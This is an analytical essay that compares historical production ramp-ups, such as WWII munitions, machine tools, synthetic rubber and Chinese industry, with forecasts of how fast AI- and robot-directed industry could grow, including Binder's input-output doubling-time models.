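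Most of the ramps in the first table are well known because they succeeded. Suppose a government starts 100 emergency programmes, of which ten raise output tenfold in a year and ninety fall short. If historians write mainly about the ten, a reader will think that emergency programmes normally achieve tenfold growth, when only one in ten did.

In a now forgotten wartime effort, hundreds of British and American chemists tried to make penicillin by chemical synthesis. Some expected synthesis to replace fermentation, but the chemists found no practical method. The US government's rubber programme also included large plantings of guayule, a desert shrub that contains natural rubber. The plantings yielded far less than 1% as much rubber as the synthetic rubber factories made in 1944 alone.

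In the American munitions programme, more items missed their production schedules than met them during the first 20 months after Pearl Harbor, according to the War Production Board. Some schedules were deliberately set too high to spur manufacturers on, so missing one was not always a failure. Even so, output of most products did not grow like that of synthetic rubber.

Despite this bias, the records in the table are sound evidence of how fast industry has grown at its best, because a single success proves that a growth rate is possible. But they are poor evidence of what to expect from a new programme. Estimating that would require a list of programmes drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as all the products in a wartime plan, including those that failed.

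## What stopped past ramps from going faster?

Different shortages held back American war production at different times. Plants and machine tools were the scarcest inputs in 1940 and 1941, metals in 1942, components such as bearings in 1943, and workers in 1944. As each shortage eased, factories could use more of the other inputs, until one of those ran short. The War Production Board wrote that "the history of war production is the history of the breaking of bottlenecks." Other ramps faced many of the same constraints, along with some that the United States largely escaped, such as a lack of foreign currency.

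### Machines that make machines

Machine tools, such as lathes, grinders and milling machines, cut metal to shape. Planes, tanks and ships all need parts made on them, and so do machine tools themselves. A new lathe could make parts for guns or for more lathes, but not both at once. American Machinist recounts that its former publisher, Mason Britton, worked out a machine-tool priority system for the government. He found that officials were eager to build new plants, but most didn't realize the buildings would be useless without tools.

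The industry was poorly suited to rapid growth. Most builders were small family companies with little capital, and special tools could take up to two years to make, according to Time's *Bottlenecks*. By the end of 1940 the industry had added 30% to its floor space, but its unfilled orders had grown to about a year's production at full capacity (Time's *1940, The First Year of War Economy*).

| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 |
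|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-tool output ($ million) | 200 | 450 | 775 or 840 | about 1,300 | – |
| Weekly hours, machine-tool workers | – | 48.2 | 51.7 | 53.4 | 50.9 |
| Weekly hours, all manufacturing | – | 38.1 | 40.6 | 42.9 | 45.0 |

The output figures up to 1941 come from Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?* and *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*, which disagree about 1941. The 1942 figure is calculated from an announcement in Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942) that the industry had more than $1 billion of unfilled orders that December, enough for nine months at the current rate. The same announcement put output at fifteen times the 1939 level, but the dollar figures imply only six or seven times. Weekly hours are from the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Survey of Current Business* (1944).

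Machine-tool output doubled about every 13 months between 1939 and 1942, though higher prices probably account for some of that growth. Munitions output grew faster, which was possible because a machine tool delivered in 1940 could still be making parts in 1944. Time magazine put a normal year's output at about $150 million, so the industry delivered roughly 17 normal years' worth of tools between 1940 and 1942. Once factories had the tools they needed, orders fell, and output peaked in 1942. Machine-tool workers' hours also fell in 1943, while hours in manufacturing as a whole kept rising.

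More tools led to more weapons only after a delay. In 1942 Time magazine reported that most weapons then in use were six months old. The plants that made them had opened in 1941, using tools ordered in late 1940.

### Metals, then components, then people

Newly equipped factories could soon use more metal than the mills could supply. In 1942 steel output rose less than 4% and refined copper output rose 8%. Aluminium output grew faster, by 75% that year and another 67% in 1943, because the United States was building new smelters. Smelting used 20,000 kilowatt-hours per ton, and in 1943 it took about 8% of American electricity.

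The U.S. Department of Commerce thought raw materials were perhaps still the hardest problem in early 1943. By the end of the year, their supply was easing and aluminium was in surplus.

Components were harder to manage than metals because there were so many of them. The LVT, a tracked landing vehicle, had 2,600 parts. Suppose a truck plant receives enough engines, axles and tyres for 1,000 trucks a month, but only enough bearings for 600. It finishes 600 trucks a month. After three months it has unused engines, axles and tyres for 1,200 more, and the steel and labour that went into them have produced nothing useful yet. If the bearing shortage ends but the plant has only enough workers to assemble 800 trucks a month, output rises by a third and labour becomes the binding constraint.

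A product with many parts can often be held up even when each part is usually on time. If a vehicle needs 50 components and each independently has a 98% chance of arriving on time, the chance that all 50 do is 36% (0.98^50).

Bearing manufacturers faced several shortages in turn. Before the war most customers wanted medium sizes, but weapons needed small and special ones, so manufacturers had to build new plants. When these were ready, there was too little alloy steel to run them at capacity. Once steel became easier to get, some of the most important plants were short of workers. Unfilled orders equalled ten months of shipments in mid-1943 and still equalled five months in September 1944, according to the War Production Board.

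Labour became scarce in many places during 1943. The number of areas with an acute shortage rose from 31 in January to 77 in November. In 1944 the armed forces averaged 11.4 million people, 2.4 million more than in 1943, and employment in munitions plants fell by about a million over the year.

The remaining shortages were mostly of particular skills in particular places. The most urgent programmes lacked between 150,000 and 250,000 workers at any time, only about 1% of employment in manufacturing, mining and construction, but some of those jobs were hard to do without. Foundry work was hot and dirty, and beginners earned about 65 cents an hour, so foundries lost workers to shipyards and aircraft plants. Truck makers then ran short of castings for axles, transmissions and engines. The Army sent about 1,100 soldiers back to foundry jobs at the end of 1944, and foundries eventually raised output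 by 20%, mainly by producing more per worker.

Longer hours raised output only up to a point. Tyre plants reached record output of heavy tyres after moving to a seven-day week, but factories that tried ten-hour days had more absences, illness and accidents. The board concluded that a 48-hour week was best for most industrial work.

### When every order is urgent

With so many shortages, the government had to decide which factory got the next load of steel or the next motor. At first it did this by rating contracts. A manufacturer had to fill an order rated A-1 before one rated A-2, and so on.

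*The Paradox of Planning* (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996) describes how these ratings lost their meaning. An official who gave a contract a low rating risked blame if it was late, but had nothing to lose by giving a high one. Contractors could pass ratings on to their suppliers and had the same incentive. So many orders became A-1 that in November 1941 the government split the category into ten, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and it later added still higher ratings. Even in 1944, almost 90% of orders for electric motors were rated AA-1, so manufacturers generally filled them in the order they arrived. As a result, some less important work went ahead of urgent work.

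Priority rules could also keep useful factories out of defence production. During the Korean War, small manufacturers needed the right machine tools to bid for defence contracts, but they needed a contract to get priority for the tools, according to the congressional report *Machine-Tool Shortages*.

The larger problem, which better ratings would not have solved, was that the government had ordered more than the economy could make. In January 1942 Roosevelt called for 60,000 planes and 45,000 tanks that year. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, was working for the War Production Board's planning committee, which Robert Nathan chaired. Kuznets compared the cost of the military's plans with what the economy could produce after meeting essential civilian needs, and checked the result against supplies of materials and labour. His March 1942 memo may have been the first to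 identify the problem.

General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply organisation, rejected the analysis that September. He distrusted dollar estimates of industrial capacity and saw no reason to lower the goals because of them. Nathan and Kuznets persisted, and in November the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the 1943 programme from about $93 billion to $80 billion. The board later valued 1943's munitions and war construction at $64.8 billion. The totals may not cover exactly the same things or use the same prices, but even the reduced goal was probably too high.

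Setting a target too high can reduce output. If mills can supply steel for 100 tanks but planners order 150, each plant may receive two-thirds of what it needs and end up with hulls it cannot finish. Planners may also use scarce steel to build factories that then have no materials to work with.

### The Controlled Materials Plan

The War Production Board announced a different system in November 1942. The Controlled Materials Plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminium, because nearly every weapon needed at least one of them. It worked as follows:

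1. The Army, Navy and other agencies told the board how much of each metal their programmes needed.
2. The board compared these requests with expected supply and gave each agency an allotment.
3. The agencies divided their allotments among their main contractors, who passed part of them on to suppliers.
4. Buyers sent an allotment number with each order, and the mills honoured it like a ration ticket.

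Officials could rate any number of orders A-1, but each allotment was for a specific quantity of metal, and the same ton of steel could not go to both tanks and ships. In the last quarter of 1943, agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel when the board expected a supply of 15.4 million. The board allotted them almost 17 million, and they passed on 15.9 million to contractors. An agency that received less metal than it wanted had to cut its programme, which also reduced its demand for workers and components.

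Many historians credit the plan with rescuing the war effort. Eliot Janeway, whose 1951 history was especially influential, pointed out that munitions output nearly doubled between 1942 and 1943. Rockoff once shared this view, but he and Landon-Lane reached a different conclusion after looking at monthly figures. Munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Using statistical tests, they found that growth in total output sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed at the end of 1943, with no acceleration when the plan took effect.

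Landon-Lane and Rockoff also argue that metals were no longer very scarce by then. In the third quarter of 1943, agencies passed on only 93% of the carbon steel that the board had allotted to them. If steel had been very scarce, they would presumably have used nearly all of it. Copper output had peaked in June, and aluminium output peaked in October as orders fell. Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare the ramp to the California gold rush and attribute it mainly to the time needed to build plants and the profits companies could make from government orders.

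Defenders of the plan can reply that output might have fallen without it. The War Production Board reported that unfilled orders for iron castings, which the plan did not cover, piled up in 1944 just as orders for rolled steel had before the plan. This suggests that the plan helped, but foundries were also short of workers, which may explain the backlog. Landon-Lane and Rockoff estimate that the plan added 1.2 percentage points to monthly munitions growth, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to +7 points, which is too wide to rule out a real effect. They doubt that output would have collapsed without the plan, since plants that had reached a high rate could normally keep it up as long as orders continued.

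The timing is strong evidence that the plan did not cause the ramp. Munitions output grew fastest in the year to July 1942, before the board announced the plan and while the priority system was breaking down. Poor coordination may still have delayed production. Gropman (1996), in *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II*, argues that the United States could have produced more weapons sooner. He notes that the government created its first board to study mobilisation in August 1939 but did not set up its final supervisory agency until May 1943.

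### Synthetic rubber

When Japan conquered Southeast Asia in early 1942, the United States lost 90% of its natural rubber supply. Growing more elsewhere would have taken years, so the government built a synthetic rubber industry instead. American companies already knew how to make synthetic rubber but had produced little of it. The main wartime type combined styrene with butadiene, a gas that producers could make from petroleum or alcohol.

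The government ordered four small plants in 1941, and the first delivered rubber in April 1942. Most of the large plants it approved after Pearl Harbor opened in 1943. One at Institute, West Virginia, made its first rubber that March, about a year after construction began.

| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic rubber (long tons) | 8,383 | 22,434 | 231,722 | 753,111 |
| Growth on previous year | – | 2.7-fold | 10.3-fold | 3.2-fold |

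Stocks of natural rubber kept the country supplied in the meantime. They fell from a peak of 633,000 tons in 1942 to 140,000 at the start of 1944, a drop almost twice as large as the synthetic plants' combined output in 1942 and 1943. Without the stockpile, even a plant built in a year would have come too late for many of the trucks and planes that needed tyres.

Synthetic rubber plants also competed with other war programmes for materials. Shipyards and refineries needed the same high-pressure valves, and refineries used some of the same petroleum for aviation fuel. To save petroleum, producers made much of their butadiene from grain alcohol. By late 1944 the shortage had moved to tyre making, where manufacturers lacked cord and carbon black, a powder that strengthens rubber. The board planned 26 new carbon black plants. Stocks of natural rubber kept falling because large tyres still required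 some.

### Constraints across all the cases

The table groups the main constraints from all the ramps. The last column is a judgement about whether more workers, engineers or managers would have removed most of the shortage.

| Constraint | Eased within months | Took a year or more | Mainly human labour or attention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Mask machines | American machine tools, shell-making machinery | Partly |
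| Materials | Mask fabric | Aluminium, synthetic rubber, polysilicon, explosives | Partly |
| Components | Ventilator parts, vaccine lipids | Bearings, rocket motors | Partly |
| Skilled labour | Liberty ship welders | South Korean steel engineers, Stinger assemblers | Yes |
| Construction time | Small plants on existing sites | War plants, steelworks | Partly |
| Energy | – | Japanese coal after 1945 | Partly |
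| Foreign exchange | – | Machinery imports in Japan and South Korea | No |
| Demand | Masks, once China promised to buy the surplus | Chinese cement and solar panels, oil tankers in the 1970s | No |
| Coordination | Emergency rules for ventilators | American priority system | Yes |

Companies usually overcame constraints within months when they could use existing buildings or teach newcomers a narrow task. They took longer when production needed a new smelter, chemical plant or forge, or skills that took years to learn. Faster production could not by itself fix a lack of demand or foreign exchange, because both depended on people outside the factory.

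The "partly" answers depend on how far back one traces a shortage. Bearings may be scarce because there are too few grinding machines, and grinding machines because there are too few skilled machinists. By that reasoning, many equipment shortages are labour shortages at an earlier stage. The machine-tool industry raised its workforce from 43,000 to 110,000 between 1939 and 1941 but still could not keep up with orders. More workers would not shorten some delays, because concrete has to harden and explosive has to cool slowly inside a shell.

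One constraint can also create another. In the summer of 1944, American aircraft makers expected the war in Europe to end soon, so they ordered less aluminium sheet and used up their stocks. The sheet mills cut production and let workers go. When Germany counterattacked in December, the military wanted more aircraft. The country had plenty of raw aluminium, but the mills could not rehire workers quickly enough to roll it.

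## Why might AI-directed industry grow faster than any past ramp?

The industrial explosion hypothesis assumes that past ramps were slow mainly because people were scarce, and that AI and robots could supply the missing labour, skill and management. Industry could then put most of its output into machines that make more machines. Researchers who accept this argument expect physical output to double about once a year, whereas South Korea's GDP took six and a half years to double in its fastest decade.

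*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers whether an AI workforce could make the economy grow about ten times faster, and examines nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks.

### Were people the main shortage?

A shortage of workers was often the main constraint, but not always. Labour limited American war production in 1944, and South Korea had to send steelworkers abroad for training. In 1942 and 1943, though, shortages of metals and components held American factories back. China had tens of millions of farmers ready to take other jobs in the 2000s, and its GDP still took seven years to double.

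In the mid-2000s, China invested about 40% of its output, and each extra yuan of annual output took about four yuan of investment. If it had invested all its output equally productively, it would have grown 25% a year (1 / 4) and doubled every three years. To double every year, an economy would also need plants that produce more for each yuan invested than China's did.

Binder argues that countries reinvest so little of their output because they lack workers. The United States consumes about four-fifths of its output, and most of its investment replaces worn-out equipment, because it couldn't staff many more factories. This is plausible for a rich country, but it explains less about China, which had spare workers and still invested less than half of its output.

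The Industrial Revolution may be a precedent for growth speeding up when a fixed input stops limiting it. *Explosive growth from substitution* describes a study of one such input, land. After 1750, population, wages and capital all grew quickly, which should have made land scarce and expensive. Land rents stayed almost flat, though, probably because coal and steam power replaced energy that had come from land. Labour could likewise stop limiting growth if machines replaced it. But British output took decades to double, so this precedent provides little evidence about whether output could double in a year.

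### Could AI supply labour, skill and management?

Binder argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, since some remote jobs already require spatial reasoning and real-time control. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the 1940s, so machines can do skilled physical work under competent control. He calculates that a robot costing $30,000, the price forecast for mass production, would pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of $30-an-hour labour. According to his longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, humanoids currently cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, although smaller ones are much cheaper.

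AI might help even more with spreading skill between plants. Willow Run and Fort Worth both took more than a year to start making bombers in quantity, although engineers at San Diego already knew how to build them. If an AI system learned to run one plant, its owner could copy the system to a hundred other plants at once. The copies would still have to deal with differences in equipment, as vaccine makers did when they moved production between plants.

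The historical evidence that better management would have sped up production is weaker. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that American munitions output did not accelerate when the Controlled Materials Plan, which rationed three metals, replaced a chaotic priority system. An AI planner could do far more than ration metals, but it could not have made more steel than the mills had capacity to produce.

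Evidence from factories using AI-controlled robots is still thin. One of the better-documented trials took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where a humanoid made by the American company Figure loaded metal parts. *Humanoid Robots Just Built 30,000 BMWs. This Is Real* (2026) reports that the robot ran for 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, or about 72 an hour, with over 99% placed accurately. The title exaggerates, since the robot did one repetitive job on cars that people and other machines built. These results show that the robot could do the job, but not whether the plant needed fewer workers or made more cars.

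### A tenfold gain before full automation?

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought expect AI to make human workers more productive before robots replace them. Workers could wear cameras that let AI watch them and give each one specific advice. AI could also redesign how factories run and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains to estimate that physical output could grow about tenfold within a few years.

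| Source of gain | Factor | Basis | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | A firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times the average | Faster workers may have to wait for machines |
| Better-run companies | 3 | Top firms are about 3 times as productive as average | Top firms may also have better workers and equipment |
| More manual workers | 2 | Office workers take manual jobs | New workers need training, tools and materials |

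Forethought's estimates multiply to 12, which it rounds to 10. Its estimate of a threefold gain from better-run companies looks the least secure. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of that gap comes from things AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management, so fixing them would raise output by about 17%. Using 1.17 instead of 3 reduces the total gain from 12-fold to 4.7-fold. If AI also made workers only 1.5 times as productive, the gain would be 3.5-fold. The estimates may differ partly because of definitions, since a company can produce more per worker simply by owning more machines.

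Doubling the manual workforce may be feasible, at least in rich countries with many office workers. The American aircraft workforce grew more than twentyfold in under four years. Extra shifts could let new workers use existing machines. But much of the wartime workforce came from other industries, and industries cannot all grow at once by recruiting from one another.

Materials are a bigger problem for the tenfold estimate. Wartime munitions makers got steel and aluminium that would otherwise have gone to civilian users. If the output of everything rose tenfold, every industry would need more materials, so none could be diverted. Better-run mills could get somewhat more from existing furnaces, but a tenfold increase would require many new ones.

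### How quickly could robots copy themselves?

Once robots can do all physical work, Forethought expects their number to double in roughly a year. It reaches this figure in two ways.

One way to estimate how fast industry could grow is to compare the value of factories with the value they add each year. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that output were new capital, manufacturing could replace its own plant and equipment in about two years. Forethought thinks AI management could cut this time by a factor of two to four. But the $5.4 trillion excludes the mines, power stations and railways that manufacturers also depend on.

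The other method is to estimate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours at twice the average pace would do $240,000 of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its price in five months. Forethought then lengthens this estimate to one or two years because companies would have to build new factories quickly, and shortens it again because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is now part of a robot's cost.

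The payback calculation uses today's wages, but if robots became plentiful, the work of one more robot would sell for much less than $240,000. A short payback time is good evidence that companies would want to buy robots, but it doesn't show that suppliers could make the gears and motors for them. Forethought acknowledges large uncertainties and concludes in its appendix that the first doublings would probably take "a few years", longer than the one-year figure in the main text.

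### Binder's input-output estimate

Binder's calculation covers the whole supply chain. He uses American government tables for 2017 that record what each of about 400 industries bought from every other, along with data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out. If industry reinvests everything it makes, its output has three uses:

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x lists the output of every industry. A·x is what industries use up in production, such as the electricity that goes into aluminium. D·x replaces worn-out equipment. B·x is the equipment needed to produce x, so g·B·x is the new equipment needed for everything to grow at rate g. Solving the equation gives the growth rate and the mix of industries that can sustain it. With only one industry, g is 0.6 if $100 of machines can make $60 of new machines a year after covering inputs and wear.

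The table shows how the doubling time changes as Binder adds costs and delays. Each row includes the ones above it.

| Assumption | Plants run today's hours | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and energy become costlier | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| New equipment and buildings take time | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
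| People consume about half of output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The cost of robots has little effect on how fast output grows. Even if robots and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, output would double in about two years at today's hours, before accounting for the other delays. Consumption has a much larger effect, which fits the Chinese calculation.

Binder thinks the true rate could be higher, because American industry chose its methods when labour was expensive. Manufacturers have spent decades replacing workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but requires more capital per factory. He estimates that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since 1947. If robot labour were cheap, an older kind of steel mill with more workers and less machinery might be better. Allowing for such changes, he puts the doubling time at four to eight months. This figure is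 less certain, partly because it assumes that producers could revive old methods for modern products.

Binder argues that even if humans still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This is a good argument about the long run, but in 1944 shortages equal to about 1% of industrial jobs held up urgent American programmes because the available workers lacked the right skills or lived in the wrong places.

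Oil is another limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building a fourfold larger economy with today's methods would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. Switching to solar power with batteries, or to nuclear power, would lengthen the doubling time to about a year and a half, even with plants running day and night. A commenter on the series objected that the solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, which is far too little for reliable power.

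All of these figures assume that full automation has already happened. A forum user who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

### Why the first doubling would take longer

Today's economy mostly produces consumer goods and services, which can't be used to build factories, and makes too few of the goods that an automated economy would need to grow. Machinery is 1.1% of American output but would be 17% in Binder's fastest-growing mix. Primary metals would rise from 0.6% to 6.7%, and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%.

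Binder illustrates the delay with a simple model. Investors put a fraction f of GDP, Y, into a new automated sector each year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. Its capital, K, grows by

dK/dt = gK + fY

Starting from nothing, after t years it has

K(t) = (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Total output has doubled when the automated sector produces as much as the old economy. That requires capital of kY, where k is the capital-output ratio, the value of capital needed for each dollar of annual output. Setting K(T) equal to kY gives the time to the first doubling:

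T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gk/f)

For example, take g as 0.6, k as 3 (roughly the American ratio) and f as 13%, about the share of American GDP that now goes into physical capital. Then gk/f is 13.8, the natural logarithm of 14.8 is 2.7, and T is 4.5 years. Later doublings would take only 1.2 years (ln 2 / 0.6), because by then the automated sector would make up most of the economy. If investors put in 0.1% of GDP instead, the first doubling would take 12.5 years. Binder's figures for the first doubling are about five and twelve years.

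Cutting investment by a factor of 130 adds only eight years, since most of the capital comes from the automated sector itself. The growth rate, g, matters more. Halving it to 0.3, with investment at 13%, delays the first doubling from 4.5 years to 6.9.

His detailed model covers 71 industries and measures the economy's size by its energy output. It holds consumption at today's level and leaves out construction delays.

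| Energy output | Plants run today's hours | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Second doubling | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| Third doubling | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |

Realistic construction delays lengthen the 2.4 years to about four. Energy grows slowly because it is already a large industry and power stations need a lot of capital. Machinery and metals could double within months.

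Converting existing industry would help much less than it did in World War II. In the model, scrapping or reusing existing buildings and equipment saves a few months at most. A car plant can make aircraft engines, but most of the country's capital is either in things like housing or in use producing goods people still need.

The 2.4-year figure also requires investment to pass 60% of output by the second year and approach 90% by the fourth. China's investment peaked at about 47% of GDP, and American war production at 43%. The Soviet Union spent 61% on defence in 1942, but many of its people starved. At roughly today's American saving rate, the first doubling would take 3.8 years, not counting construction delays.

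### Comparing the model with the record

A first doubling of energy output in about four years would be close to the fastest on record. Soviet electricity output doubled every 3.8 years between 1928 and 1940, and China's every five and a half years between 2000 and 2007. However, American power plants already generate more than 4 trillion kilowatt-hours a year, so doubling their output in four years would mean adding over 1 trillion a year on average, more than twice what China added in 2025. The later doublings would be much faster than any on record. But utilities have usually built only as much as customers wanted, so past growth may understate how fast they could have built.

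Machinery output would also have to grow at a record pace. Its share of total output would rise sixteenfold, or four doublings. American machine-tool output doubled every 13 months between 1939 and 1942. At that pace, four doublings would take more than four years, even if the rest of the economy did not grow. Machinery output might grow faster if robots could replace scarce machinists, but machine-tool makers would still need machine tools to build more of them.

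### How many robots could factories build?

Denain and Rivière estimate that, besides humanoids and robotic arms, manufacturers made 81,000 four-legged robots, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) in 2025. The Chinese company UBTECH shipped 1,079 full-size humanoids that year, according to Evidence Engineering's *Humanoid Robots in 2026*. A line that opened in Foshan in March 2026 makes one humanoid every half hour and is meant to make 10,000 a year. CNMRA reports that Figure has gone from making one robot a day to one an hour, but that it expects to make only about 55 a week and has built 350 in total.

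Denain and Rivière also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think factories could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. To reach the higher range from about 200,000 a year, output would have to double every six to eight months, close to the pace of American munitions production. They assume that ordinary people run the expansion, and they mostly leave out robots building robots.

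The time needed to make gear units and build factories would limit early robot production more than a lack of workers, so AI would have to speed up both to make much difference. By one estimate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, which some 40,000 people could build and 40,000 to 120,000 could run. The United States employed far more people than that in aircraft plants during the Second World War.

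Todd thinks converted car plants could be making roughly a billion robots a year, perhaps in under five years. From his starting figure of 10,000 a year, output would have to double every three and a half months. Penicillin output grew slightly faster, but on a much smaller scale. A billion robots at $10,000 each would be worth $10 trillion, nearly a tenth of the world economy. Todd calculates that without conversion, output would take 17 years to reach a billion a year if it doubled annually. He guesses that superintelligent AI could make the scale-up two to ten times faster than past ones, but offers no measurements to support this.

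The scenario AI 2027 describes the US government using a superintelligent AI to industrialise rapidly and build robots. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025), the scenario draws on the United States going from no bombers to one an hour in three years during World War II, and suggests that an AI company could buy Ford for its factories. The bomber figure resembles Ford's record at Willow Run, but the country as a whole didn't start from zero, since other plants were already making bombers. Willow Run was also a new plant, so it is poor evidence for how fast a company could convert existing ones.

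One objection to the AI 2027 scenario is that AI and industry would have to improve each other gradually, because better AI needs more chips and more chips need more factories. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* explains that, in the scenario, smarter AI researchers could instead get more from the chips they already have. That may speed up AI research, but building robots would still require steel.

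Other forecasts are much slower. A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expects the move from a fully capable prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots to take 10 to 20 years. Morgan Stanley forecasts 13 million humanoids in use by 2035, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). If factories reached Denain and Rivière's plausible range by the end of 2030, they could build that many in one to three years. Much of the gap comes from Denain and Rivière's assumption that robots become highly capable in 2027.

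For now, weak demand limits humanoid robot production more than the supply of parts does. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that existing supply chains should support even the most optimistic near-term production plans. Melonee Wise, a former executive at the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, told the magazine that she didn't think anyone had found a use that would require several thousand humanoids at one site.

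## Why might past ramps overstate what AI-directed industry could do?

The fastest wartime ramps had advantages that AI-directed industry might lack. Manufacturers could divert materials from civilian goods, their products were simpler, and governments let them build quickly, bought what they made and tolerated accidents. Losing some of these advantages would slow an AI-driven expansion only in its first years, but slow factory construction could delay every doubling.

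### Redirection works only once

War production rose from 11% of American national product in 1941 to 43% in 1944, while Moore's index of industrial materials hardly rose after 1941. The larger share would have nearly quadrupled war production even without growth in total output. If the country had given up everything else, war production could have grown ninefold (1 / 0.11), but no further unless total output grew. An expansion of all output can't draw on other industries in this way.

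However, the American ramp began in mid-1940 with large new plants that the government paid for and private companies ran, according to *Industrial Mobilization* (Cancian, Saxton and colleagues, 2020). The first contracts were with DuPont, for an explosives plant, and Chrysler, for a tank factory. Converting civilian industry became necessary only after Pearl Harbor, when production targets outgrew these plants.

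This objection makes Chinese steel, which grew mostly through new plants, a closer precedent for Binder's forecast than American munitions. It does not affect his growth model, which counts the equipment that every industry would have to build.

### Are modern products harder to make?

The table compares wartime aircraft with the F-35, the main American fighter today. The wartime labor hours and supplier counts come from *The Production Record*, and the F-35 labor hours are official figures reported in The War Zone's *It Takes 41,500 Hours Of Labor To Build A Single F-35A*. The parts counts, from the consultancy Strategos and the website Military Machine, are rough.

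| | Wartime aircraft | F-35 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour hours per plane | P-47 fighter: 22,200 (January 1943), 9,100 (January 1944) | F-35A: 41,541 (2017) |
| Parts | B-24 bomber: about 488,000 | Over 300,000 |
| Suppliers | B-24: up to 100 direct subcontractors; B-29: thousands | 1,650 to 1,900 |

An F-35A took 4.6 times as many labour hours to build as a P-47 did in 1944, but it is also about three times as heavy. Its empty weight is 29,300 pounds (Lockheed Martin, 2020), while a P-47 weighed roughly 10,000. The F-35A therefore took 1.4 hours per pound and the P-47 took 0.9, down from 2.2 a year earlier. If the F-35A figure leaves out some suppliers' labour, the gap is wider. Lockheed has also improved with practice. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Production Efficiencies Pushing Down F-35 Unit Cost*, the company said that hours per plane had fallen from 153,000 in 2011 to about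 50,000.

Waiting for parts is a bigger problem. The newsletter *Building the Jet* puts the time to build an F-35 at 18 months, including slow-to-make items such as engines. All 110 F-35s that Lockheed delivered in 2024 were late, by an average of 238 days, Task & Purpose reported. Problems with a hardware and software upgrade caused some of the delay, but suppliers were also struggling. A 2025 Lockheed study found 48 parts that suppliers couldn't make enough of, according to Defense News' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026).

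Cancian and colleagues estimate that replacing America's major weapons would take an average of 8.4 years at existing plants' maximum rates, compared with 13.8 years at normal rates. A surge would therefore raise output by only about 60%. Weapons with civilian counterparts, such as trucks, would take less time to replace.

Robots also have more in common with cars than with fighter jets. Binder notes that a humanoid needs mostly the same metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors as a car. A car of the early 1940s had around 15,000 parts, and a petrol car today has about 30,000, counting every screw. An electric car needs no engine or exhaust, but it adds a large battery and many computer chips. A chip shortage cut world car production by roughly 10 million vehicles in 2021, although many of the missing chips cost only a few dollars. But China's electric-car output grew fivefold between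 2020 and 2022, so even a complex product can ramp quickly when most of its suppliers are already in place.

AI could help with the planning that complex products require. The five leading American airframe makers employed an average of 3,500 people each in 1938 and over 100,000 in 1943. A study cited in *The Production Record* found that one of the main limits on their growth was the time they needed to build up their management. AI might also make robots practical for smaller production runs. In The War Zone's *Building The F-35*, a Lockheed engineer says that robots drill more than 20,000 holes in each plane, but that production volumes are often too low to justify the cost of using robots.

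Complexity should matter most in the first years, when a few scarce parts can delay everything else. It gives less reason to doubt Binder's long-run growth rate, because his 2017 data already include the components and equipment that modern industry uses.

### How long does a new factory take?

For Tesla's plants, first output in this table means the first cars delivered.

| Plant | Groundbreaking | First output | Time |
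|---|---|---|---|
| Fort Worth bomber plant | April 1941 | April 1942 | 12 months |
| Calship (Liberty ships) | January 1941 | Early 1942 | 13 months |
| Willow Run bomber plant | April 1941 | September 1942 | 17 months |
| Tesla, Shanghai | January 2019 | December 2019 | 12 months |
| Tesla, Texas | July 2020 | April 2022 | 21 months |
| Tesla, near Berlin | Spring 2020 | March 2022 | about 22 months |
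| TSMC chip plant, Arizona | April 2021 | Late 2024 | about 3.5 years |

Tesla's Shanghai factory was as quick as the fastest wartime plants, so modern products don't always need longer construction times. But a factory can produce its first output long before it reaches full production, which took Willow Run about three years.

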